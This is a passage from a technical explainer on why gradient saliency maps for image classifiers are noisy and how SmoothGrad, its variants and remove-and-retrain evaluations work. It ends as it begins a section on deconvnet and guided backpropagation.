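| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues found that the coin-flip assumption holds on average with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, and by layer 50 units tend to be always active or always inactive. The assumption also doesn't fit the comparison that matters most for a saliency map, between a photograph and an almost identical copy. If the two share 99% of their active units in every layer, the same count of paths gives a correlation of 0.99^L for L layers, which is 0.79 for 24 layers and 0.37 for 100.

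More importantly, the theorems hold only for random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and called its effect on training an open problem. They also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, the gradients for different images became unrelated much faster in networks without skip connections than in networks with them, as the theory predicts.

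They also arranged the initial weights of some networks so that the ReLUs cancelled out and each network started as a linear function, whose gradient cannot shatter. With up to 198 layers, these networks learned about as well as residual networks. Ordinary networks of that depth did worse than a linear model, which reached 40% accuracy. This is good evidence that shattering interferes with learning, but they did not examine saliency maps of the trained networks. The noise in those maps probably isn't simply left over from the random initial weights, because Shah and colleagues found that gradients after training were uncorrelated with the initial ones.

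### Sharp fluctuations after training

A trained network could have derivatives that change sharply over very short distances. Suppose the slope of a score alternates between 6 and −4 every 0.001 units. Over a distance of 1, the score rises by 1 and never strays more than 0.005 from a straight line. Yet the derivative at any single point is 6 or −4, far from the average slope of 1. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, with sudden changes of slope between them, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. If the derivatives of different pixels jump independently, a map computed at one point will look like static.

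*SmoothGrad* proposes this explanation and illustrates it with a plot from a trained ImageNet classifier. The plot follows a straight line from a photograph to a copy with a small amount of random noise added, too little for a person to notice. The network classifies every image along the line correctly. The plot shows the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel, each as a fraction of the largest derivative in the whole image. These fractions change a great deal along the line. Because they are relative to the largest derivative, the changes can't be explained by the whole map becoming brighter or dimmer.

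The plot shows one pixel in one image, and *SmoothGrad* calls the explanation a conjecture. The paper uses it to justify averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, but acknowledges that averaging might help for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from a weather model that combines convolutions with attention. The model predicts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. The researchers computed the gradient of the predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to the west–east wind at high altitude, then added random noise to that wind. Up to a certain noise level, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 km on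 average, or four to six grid points. When they fed the model its own forecasts to predict five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

The gradient of a trained network can change considerably while its output hardly changes. This contrast may make the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is, because the noise affected only one of the model's 21 input quantities, and the forecast could rely on the other 20. Essafouri and colleagues also found that the bright areas of the map moved to neighbouring places instead of flickering in place. They attribute this partly to max-pooling. If two positions in a block hold 7.00 and 6.99, a tiny change can make the second one larger, and the whole backward value then moves to it. Noise can also activate inactive ReLU units and so open new routes for the backward pass. For attention layers, they argue that noise can change which positions the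 network attends to, but they present this as a motivation rather than a proof.

Removing the sudden switches is another way to test the explanation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a formula to replace hard on/off decisions with gradual ones, which avoids repeated runs on noisy inputs. The paper applies the method to convolutional networks and transformers and reports that averaging over noise complements it, so the hard switches may not be the only source of fluctuation.

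### Irrelevant features that pass the ReLUs

Saliency maps often have bright specks in the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim et al., 2019) argues that this happens because networks don't filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU lets any positive value through, whether or not it helps to identify the class. As long as a background feature keeps units active in every layer, gradients can pass back through those units to the background pixels.

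In their first test, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 pixel patch of random values. The patch had nothing to do with the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the trained network's saliency maps were still bright inside the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be "untruthful", but this only follows if a map is supposed to show evidence for the class. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so the network may well respond to a change in the corner as it would to a change elsewhere. The gradient would then correctly measure sensitivity, as it did for the null block in BlockMNIST.

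In their second test, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off activations in the intermediate layers, either on the object or in the background, in random order. After each step they measured how far the correct class's logit was above the highest of the other nine. Switching off object activations reduced this lead much more than switching off background activations. But when they inspected the activations by eye, the network seemed to retain background features about as often as object features. The argument depends most on this second observation, but they left measuring it to later research.

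They also followed the backward pass of Inception v4, a large ImageNet classifier, layer by layer. Background values were fairly small near the output but grew as the pass approached the pixels. They attribute this growth to the repeated multiplication in the chain rule.

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes these values before they can grow. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and Rᵢ the value that reaches it in the backward pass. The ordinary rule passes Rᵢ on if aᵢ > 0. RectGrad passes it on only if

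aᵢ · Rᵢ > τ,

where the threshold τ is a chosen percentile of these products within the layer. At the 98th percentile, only the top 2% get through. In the last step, the method multiplies the result by the input and keeps the positive values.

Kim and colleagues justify the product with an example. Let the score be

S = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄

at the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The largest activation is a₁ and the largest derivative belongs to a₄, but a₄ is zero and contributes nothing. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so the strongest support for the class comes from a₂. The product for a₃ is larger in size, but it counts against the class, so RectGrad blocks it.

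RectGrad maps had less brightness in the background than those of the other methods tested, and differed less between neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues also blanked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and retrained networks on the results, much as in DiffROAR. They summarised the accuracy curves as areas, where a lower number means a better ranking:

| Ranking of pixels | Highest-ranked pixels blanked | Lowest-ranked pixels blanked |
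|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Gradient times input did nearly as well as RectGrad when the highest-ranked pixels were blanked, so multiplying by the input may account for most of the gain in that test. RectGrad had a much clearer lead when the lowest-ranked pixels were blanked, which fits its purpose of discarding what is irrelevant.

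But a cleaner map does not confirm the proposed cause, because any rule that discards 98% of the values in every layer will produce a sparse map, whatever made the original noisy. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the gradient differs so much between neighbouring background pixels, only why it isn't zero. If every background pixel had the same small derivative, the background would be evenly grey.

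### Pooling and strides

The layers that shrink an image can produce such differences directly. Many networks do this with a stride of 2, which means that a grid of weights moves two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with an image of 16 by 16 pixels, all equal to 1, and this grid of weights:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

With a stride of 2, each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output therefore repeats the grid across the whole image, with three values of 1 and one of −1 in every block of four pixels. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights, and its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, without any pattern. (A map of absolute values would hide the pattern in this example, but not if the weights differed in size.)

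Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it passes the gradient back to only one position in each block. Average pooling, which replaces a block with its mean, would divide the gradient equally among the positions.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the noise in input gradients with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves from coarse to fine. Strong fine waves, or high frequencies, make a map look grainy. In a ResNet50, the high frequencies in the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies. VGG16 showed a similar pattern.

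They then tested whether the fine detail matters to the network by predicting how the score would change for slightly altered images, first with the full gradient and then with its high frequencies removed. The filtered gradient predicted the change almost as well as the full one, and better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random values. The strength of this result depends on how the images were altered, because fine detail in the gradient would barely affect the prediction for a change that is smooth across the image.

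FORGrad, a remedy for this noise, removes all frequencies in a gradient map above a cut-off chosen for each combination of network and attribution method. On a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of their rank in the map, it improved every gradient method tried. The cut-offs were chosen to maximise this same score on training images, so an improvement on other images was likely, though not guaranteed. The FORGrad paper also reports that gradient maps have more high-frequency content than maps from methods that cover parts of an image and measure how the output changes. Some of that difference is inevitable, because covering whole regions at a time cannot produce fine detail.

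### Transformers

Vision transformers have no max-pooling in their standard form, but their maps are noisy too. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine the patches through attention. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace the noise to two sources. They write each layer as

F(X) = L(X) · X + B,

where B is a constant and L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on the input, as attention weights do. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts. One is L(X), the operation that the layer actually applies to this input. The other describes how that operation would change if the input changed.

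The second part can be large even when the operation is nearly constant. Take a single number x and let F(x) = g(x) · x with

g(x) = 1 + 0.01 · sin(1000x).

The factor g(x) always lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The derivative of x · g(x) is g(x) + x · g′(x), and near x = 1 the second term varies between about −10 and 10. A ReLU has no such term, because its factor is 0 or 1 and changes only where the ReLU turns on or off.

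DAVE drops the second part, but this leaves a grid pattern that follows the patches. The grid stays in place when the image moves, so DAVE computes results for slightly moved copies with small random noise added, moves each result back to the original position, and averages them. This removes most of the grid in the examples that Wróbel and colleagues show. But the result is no longer the derivative of the network's output. The discarded part includes the effect that a pixel has by changing where the network attends, which may be part of what a user wants to know.

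Gradient maps from other transformers show different patterns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on several model designs, including Swin, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. Swin's gradient maps had a fine texture that lined up with these windows, although the paper reports this as a visual impression, not a measurement.

### Could the noise be real?

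*SmoothGrad* also mentions a simpler possibility, that the maps are accurate and the network relies on pixels scattered across the image. The maps are always accurate in the sense that the derivatives are correct, but it is unclear whether they describe more than an extremely small neighbourhood of the image, and whether the scattered pixels carry evidence for the class.

Adversarial perturbations support the first of these, since they work only if the scattered sensitivities hold over at least some distance. The retraining test by Kim and colleagues counts against the second, because the plain gradient ranked pixels no better than chance. That result isn't conclusive, because, as with DiffROAR, a retrained network might use different pixels from the original.

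The explanations predict different things, and most of the tests are easy to run on a trained network:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering that survives training | Trained networks have less stable gradients the deeper they are, especially without skip connections | Depth and skip connections make no difference after training |
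| Sharp local fluctuation | Two images that look identical have very different maps | The map stays the same when a little noise is added |
| Irrelevant features | The specks lie where activations can be switched off with little effect on the score | The object is as grainy as the background |
| Pooling and strides | The pattern follows the network's grid and is present before training | The pattern remains without strides or max-pooling |
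| Reliance on scattered pixels | Visible changes to those pixels move the score as the gradient predicts | Such changes have no more effect than changes to random pixels |

So far, the evidence is strongest for pooling, because Muzellec and colleagues changed the pooling and saw the noise change with it. But several explanations can be true of the same network. For example, when a tiny change in the input moves the maximum in a pooling block, the result is both a pooling artefact and a sharp fluctuation.

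Pooling can't explain all of the noise either, because adversarially trained networks have much cleaner gradient maps than ordinary networks of the same design, with the same strides and pooling layers. Some of the noise must therefore come from the weights that ordinary training produces.

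## What does SmoothGrad compute, and does averaging over noise help?

SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an input. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every value of every copy. The noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
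3. Average the n gradients, position by position.

With ε₁, …, εₙ for the noise, the result is

(1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ).

*SmoothGrad* states σ as a percentage of the input range, the largest value minus the smallest. On a scale from 0 to 255, 10% is a standard deviation of 25.5, which makes a photograph look distinctly grainy. On an ImageNet classifier, noise of 10% to 20% seemed to give sharp maps that kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. The maps became smoother with more copies but hardly changed beyond 50. Researchers still use these settings. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up maps of which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction.

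### The gradient of a blurred network

Imagine a second network whose score for an image is the original network's average score over all noisy copies of that image:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)].

This amounts to blurring the score function with a Gaussian. (The blur is across the space of possible images, and the photograph itself stays sharp.) The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

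∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of the blurred network.

Averaging over noise helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the part of the function that still slopes. The earlier example of saturation, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a slope of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above, so the plain gradient at x = 1.5 is 0. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy falls below 1 if its noise is more than one standard deviation below the mean, which happens for about 16% of copies. Those copies have a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is about 0.16. With σ = 0.1, a copy would need noise more than five standard deviations below the mean, so the average is practically 0.

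Averaging also removes sharp fluctuations. For the score whose slope alternates between 6 and −4 every 0.001 units, noise that spans many of these intervals brings the average gradient close to 1, the overall slope.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found a second description of the same quantity. They compared SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that feeds altered copies of an input to a model and fits a simple model to the outputs. Their variant, C-LIME, uses Gaussian noise and an ordinary linear fit. They proved that with unlimited copies it gives the same result as SmoothGrad, namely

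E[∂S/∂xᵢ (x + ε)] = Cov(εᵢ, S(x + ε)) / σ².

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope of the score against the noise in pixel i, and it contains no derivatives. The equality comes from integration by parts, since the derivative of the Gaussian density p(ε) is −ε · p(ε)/σ².

Small ripples in the score therefore can't have much effect on SmoothGrad. Srinivas and Fleuret's sine wave, with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, changes a plain gradient by up to 10. Because the wave changes the score by at most 0.001, the formula above limits its effect on SmoothGrad to at most 0.8 · 0.001/σ, which is 0.0016 for σ = 0.5.

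### Is it really smoothing?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series. For a single input it reads

f′ + (σ²/2) · f‴ + (σ⁴/8) · f⁽⁵⁾ + …,

where f‴ and f⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives. They found no term in it that corresponds to smoothing, only the plain gradient plus higher derivatives, and concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

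The conclusion doesn't follow, because this series is what a Gaussian blur looks like when written out. For the wave f = sin(kx), the plain gradient is k · cos(kx), and the series adds up to

k · cos(kx) · exp(−k²σ²/2).

The last factor suppresses rapid waves. With σ = 0.2, the largest slope of a wave with k = 5 falls from 5 to 3.0, while that of a wave with k = 25 falls from 25 to about 0.0001. A slow wave with k = 1 keeps nearly all of its slope, but that slope is only 1. The averaged gradient therefore mostly reflects changes in the score over distances comparable to σ. Essafouri and colleagues cite research that describes SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter for a similar reason and found that its maps change drastically with the noise level.

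The series is also unreliable for ReLU networks. In the saturation example, every derivative at x = 1.5 is zero, so every term of the series is zero, although the true average is 0.16. Seo and colleagues assume a smooth function while acknowledging that most networks are only piecewise smooth. They defend this by citing theoretical results that networks can closely approximate any smooth function. They did not test the series numerically because computing the higher derivatives of a real network is intractable.

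### How many copies, and how much noise?

Computing the exact average would take infinitely many noisy copies. With n copies, the typical error is the standard deviation of the individual gradients divided by √n. In the saturation example, 50 copies give an average of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.05. For the slope that alternates between 6 and −4, the standard deviation is 5, so 50 copies give an average of 1 with a standard error of 0.7. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 2,500 copies. A map that no longer changes visibly after 50 copies can still contain substantial sampling error where the gradient fluctuates strongly.

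Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds on how many noisy copies of the input are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. The bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of input values, while the bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of input values. In experiments on synthetic data and data from areas such as finance and online shopping, both methods needed far fewer copies than their bounds, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME.

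Adding more noisy copies can't remove every kind of noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit. The linear score with random weights from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its gradient is the same at every input, so averaging changes nothing and the map still looks like static. Averaging reduces variation between pixels only where the gradient's variation between inputs causes it. For the same reason, it can't remove suppressors from a linear model's map.

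A larger σ makes the map more stable but less local. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the rate at which the expected map can change with the input is at most proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ, so doubling σ halves the bound. For example, the true slope of f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. With σ = 0.5, the averaged slope falls gradually from 0.84 at x = 0.5 to 0.16 at x = 1.5, so it misstates the effect of a tiny change in x at both points.

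Even modest noise moves an image far from the original. If black and white differ by 1 in each value, adding 10% noise to an image with 30,000 values puts nearly all noisy copies at a distance of about 0.1 · √30,000 ≈ 17 from the original. The noise also pushes some values outside the valid range. For example, a fully white pixel goes above the maximum value in half of the copies.

### The original evidence

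*SmoothGrad* evaluated its maps by visual inspection because there was no ground truth to compare them with. The two criteria were whether the bright pixels lay on the object and whether the map distinguished between two objects in the same picture. The models were Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits.

The SmoothGrad paper reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients and integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. Guided backpropagation, which changes the rule at the ReLUs, gave the sharpest maps but often failed when the background was uniform. Averaging over noise also improved the appearance of maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

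For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the SmoothGrad paper computes one map per class, scales both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. A good method should leave positive values on one animal and negative values on the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best in the examples shown, again judged by eye.

These observations show that people find the maps clearer. They are weak evidence about the network, because a method that only traced objects would do well on the first criterion regardless of what the network used. The researchers also knew which method had produced each map, and the paper gives no scores or error rates.

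They also tried training the networks on noisy images. Noise in training made the maps clearer even without averaging, and noise in both places gave the most coherent maps. A linear score w·x with a squared-error loss shows one reason. Averaged over the noise, the loss for a target y is

(w·x − y)² + σ² · Σᵢ wᵢ².

The second term penalizes large weights, which are the score's input gradient, so this form of training favours networks with smaller gradients. Adding noise during training also exposes the network to the kind of image that SmoothGrad later gives it. But, as with adversarial training, the clearer map describes the newly trained network rather than the original.

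### Averages of absolute values and squares

Signed gradients can cancel when averaged. Suppose a score contains the term |p − q|, where p and q are neighbouring pixels, so it responds to an edge in either direction. In a uniform region p equals q, and noise makes p brighter than q in half of the copies. The term's derivative with respect to p is +1 in those copies and −1 in the others, so the signed average is 0 even though the network is sensitive to p in every copy.

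Several variants avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values or squares. VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced, takes the variance of the gradients instead. These quantities can differ greatly:

| Gradients of the noisy copies | Signed average | Average absolute value | Average square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
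| Half 6, half −4 | 1 | 5 | 26 | 25 |

Averaging the signed gradients estimates the slope of the blurred score. Averaging their absolute values or squares estimates how strongly the network responds to a pixel for inputs near the original, regardless of sign. Maps are usually drawn by taking the absolute value after averaging, which can't recover positive and negative gradients that have already cancelled.

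The variance measures only how much the gradient changes. For a linear score it is zero for every pixel, however important the pixel is. Seo and colleagues showed that the plain gradient drops out of VarGrad's series altogether, and the leading term for pixel i is

σ² · Σⱼ (∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)².

VarGrad maps curvature. The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their signed average plus their variance, and the variance often makes up most of the total.

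### Noise in the weights, and displaced maps

NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input. It estimates the gradient of the average output of many slightly different networks. This avoids feeding the network grainy images, but none of the perturbed networks is the one that made the prediction. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input.

WassersteinGrad, a 2026 method by Essafouri and colleagues, addresses a different problem: noise can move the bright areas of the gradient map to nearby positions, as it did in their weather model. If a spot is at position 10 in one map and position 14 in another, the ordinary average has two spots, each half as bright. WassersteinGrad instead searches for the map that can be turned into all the noisy maps with the least total movement of brightness, which puts one spot near position 12. It first has to take absolute values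 and scale each map to sum to 1. A second version multiplies the result by the plain gradient to recover the signs.

The comparison covered 100 episodes of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies per map. On a measure of how much small changes to the input alter the map's pattern, WassersteinGrad scored about 21 times lower than SmoothGrad in forecasts one hour ahead. The gain in faithfulness, measured by removing highly ranked parts of the input, is much less certain. In forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. WassersteinGrad took about twice as long to compute.

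The stability is plausible, but position 12 is a fair compromise only if the two spots were one feature that shifted. If the network used two separate features in different copies, the map marks a place where neither copy had a large gradient.

### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known numerical test of SmoothGrad, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which DiffROAR later adapted. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked values in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

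Removing a random 90% of each ImageNet picture cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore happened because the images looked unfamiliar, rather than because information was missing.

They also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, correctly showing that the ranking was bad. But all 16 features shared a disturbance, and the original model could use the 12 uninformative ones as suppressors to cancel it, so removing them did harm that model. ROAR therefore tests where the information about the class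 lies, and gives little weight to a pixel that a network relies on as a suppressor.

For photographs, they used ResNet-50 networks on three data sets, averaged 15 noisy copies per map, and trained five networks for each setting. The accuracies with 90% of the values removed on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food 101 were:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
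| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking and worse than a single gradient, though it took 15 times as much computation as the single gradient. The squared version and VarGrad did far better than anything else. Hooker and colleagues point out that the squared version, which the original paper doesn't describe, was the default in its published code. Some maps labeled SmoothGrad may therefore be averages of squared gradients.

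The signed average's poor result needs careful interpretation because the test ranked values with their signs. Removing the top 90% left the 10% with the most negative averages, which can be among the largest in magnitude. The same paper reports the reverse test, in which a new network is given only the top 10%. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad's top 10% gave 64.64% accuracy, almost the same as its bottom 10%. The plain gradient's top 10% gave 57.51%, and a random 10% gave 37.24%.

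So the pixels at both ends of the SmoothGrad ranking preserved nearly all the information about the class, and more of it than those at both ends of the plain gradient ranking. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the SmoothGrad ranking is worse than chance. Saliency maps normally show absolute values, but the results table has no ranking by the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average. For single gradients, squaring alone moved the ranking from worse than random to slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues put less weight on the reverse test because most methods scored similarly on it.

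As with DiffROAR, the positions of the removed pixels may also help the retrained network, a limitation that Srinivas and Fleuret note for ROAR.

### Does the test reward blur?

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared version and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other rankings removed scattered pixels, but they left open why. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the network: neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in, but a solid gap destroys information.

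They first compared two random rankings on another set of bird photographs. Removing half of each image as random single pixels left accuracy at 70.99%, while removing the same area as one random rectangle left it at 28.15%. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 61.95% and 5.33%. Neither ranking used any information about a network, but judged by the drop in accuracy, the rectangles would count as an excellent explanation.

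They then took finished saliency maps from several methods, including SmoothGrad and its squared version, and blurred them or applied max-pooling. This can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling improved it in 74. A variant of ROAR designed to reduce the clues from the mask's shape gave similar counts of 78 and 76. Across the unprocessed maps, a measure of mask patchiness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy.

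This considerably weakens the case for the squared version. Its lead on ROAR may come largely from the compact regions it marks, though the result doesn't show that those regions are the wrong ones. Testing this would require comparing the plain-gradient and squared rankings at equal patchiness. Song and colleagues recommend reporting patchiness alongside the score.

Blurring the finished map can also work as well as SmoothGrad, or better, on other tests, and it needs only one backward pass. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used a test that places several images in a grid and measures how much of the map falls in the correct cell. It reports that blurring the maps of integrated gradients and gradient times input located the correct cell better than applying SmoothGrad to those methods, except for gradient times input on one ResNet.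 Blurring averages neighbouring pixels of one gradient, while SmoothGrad averages the same pixel over many inputs. Averaging neighbours may be the more direct approach if the aim is just to find the relevant region.

A smooth map can also score well just because it is simple. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) evaluates maps with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. SmoothGrad raised the scores of plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients by 0.295, 0.468 and 0.475. Maps with less pixel noise are easier to compress, so some of the gain may have little to do with the classifier.

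### Does the blurred network explain the original?

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate, which is easier to visualize than the network it replaces. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original gradient faithfully.

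Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input often can't recover the gradient at the input itself. Suppose a score rises with slope 1 within 0.1 of the input and falls with slope −1 everywhere beyond. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, about 16% of the noisy copies land on the rising part, so the average gradient is 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68, which has the opposite sign to the true gradient.

Yet the smoothed gradient better predicts how the score responds to changes large enough for people to see. Raising the input by 0.5 raises the score by 0.1 and then lowers it by 0.4, a net fall of 0.3. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.5, and the smoothed gradient a fall of 0.34. The result from Agarwal and colleagues supports this reading, because a linear fit to the original network's outputs describes that network's behaviour, though over a neighbourhood rather than at a point.

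The neighbourhood SmoothGrad averages over may not be relevant to the original prediction. A photograph with random noise added is unlike the images most networks were trained on, so a network may respond to it in ways unrelated to how it classified the clean photograph. Shah and colleagues' experiment also shows that a stable map isn't necessarily evidence of what the network used, since SmoothGrad still highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as an assumption that a study should report, like the choice of a reference input.

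Agreement between SmoothGrad and another method can add some confidence if the other method works differently. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) analyzed game-playing networks with layer-wise relevance propagation, then repeated their main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the input. Comparing SmoothGrad with the input-altering method is more informative than comparing it with plain gradients, because SmoothGrad and plain gradients rely on the same derivatives.

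A user can check whether the noise level is suitable with almost no extra computation, because computing the gradients already requires the score of every noisy copy. If nearly all the copies keep the original predicted class with a similar score, the average at least concerns the same prediction. If many copies change class, the map mixes the explanation of one prediction with the sensitivities of others, and σ should be smaller.

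## How do deconvnet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass?

SmoothGrad averages many ordinary backward passes, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation each use a single modified one. At each ReLU unit, these two methods set negative values in the incoming backward signal to zero. Researchers developed them to find out what activates a unit inside a network, and others soon used them to explain classifications.

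### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in a photograph activate a given unit. This is easy in the first layer, where the weights multiply pixels and form a small picture. A unit in the fifth layer only receives the outputs of other units, so its weights do not look like anything. Zeiler and Fergus therefore adapted the deconvolutional network, an earlier method for learning features without labels. In their version it learns nothing and reuses the weights of the trained network. It works as follows:

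1. Run an image through the network. In every max-pooling block, record which position held the largest number. This record is called a switch.
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool. Send each value to the position stored in its switch and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter. Spread each value over the positions that fed the unit, in proportion to the weights, and add up the contributions where they overlap. In a convolutional layer, this amounts to applying the same grid of weights flipped vertically and horizontally.
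6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the pixels are reached.

The rectification in step 4 is not part of the chain rule. Zeiler and Fergus justified it by noting that a ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so the reconstructed outputs should be non-negative too.

They applied the method to the nine strongest activations of each feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image. Second-layer maps responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer maps to dog faces and birds' legs. The reconstructions showed that one fifth-layer map responded to grass in the background of its nine photographs, which otherwise seemed to have little in common.

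### Using the pictures to improve a network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to look for faults in the network that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, so they reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels. The aliasing disappeared, and the top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their copy of the original network to 16.5% for a single modified network.

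*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that Clarifai used deconvnet to choose its network designs for the 2013 classification task, which it won with an error of 11.7%.

The lower error shows that the diagnosis was useful, but not how much the diagnosis depended on the deconvnet, since anyone can inspect first-layer filters directly. It is also weak evidence about the pictures from higher layers. Zeiler and Fergus checked those by sliding a grey square across three photographs. When the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction, the activity of the feature map dropped sharply, as it should if the reconstruction is accurate.

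The same test showed that the pattern that activates a unit most strongly may not determine the predicted class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest top-layer feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classifier depended on a dog.

### One step away from the gradient

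Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the ordinary backward pass, layer by layer:

| Layer | Ordinary backward pass | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Apply the flipped filter | Apply the flipped filter |
| Max-pooling | Send the value to the position of the maximum | Send the value to the position of the maximum |
| ReLU | Keep the value if the unit was active | Keep the value if it is positive |

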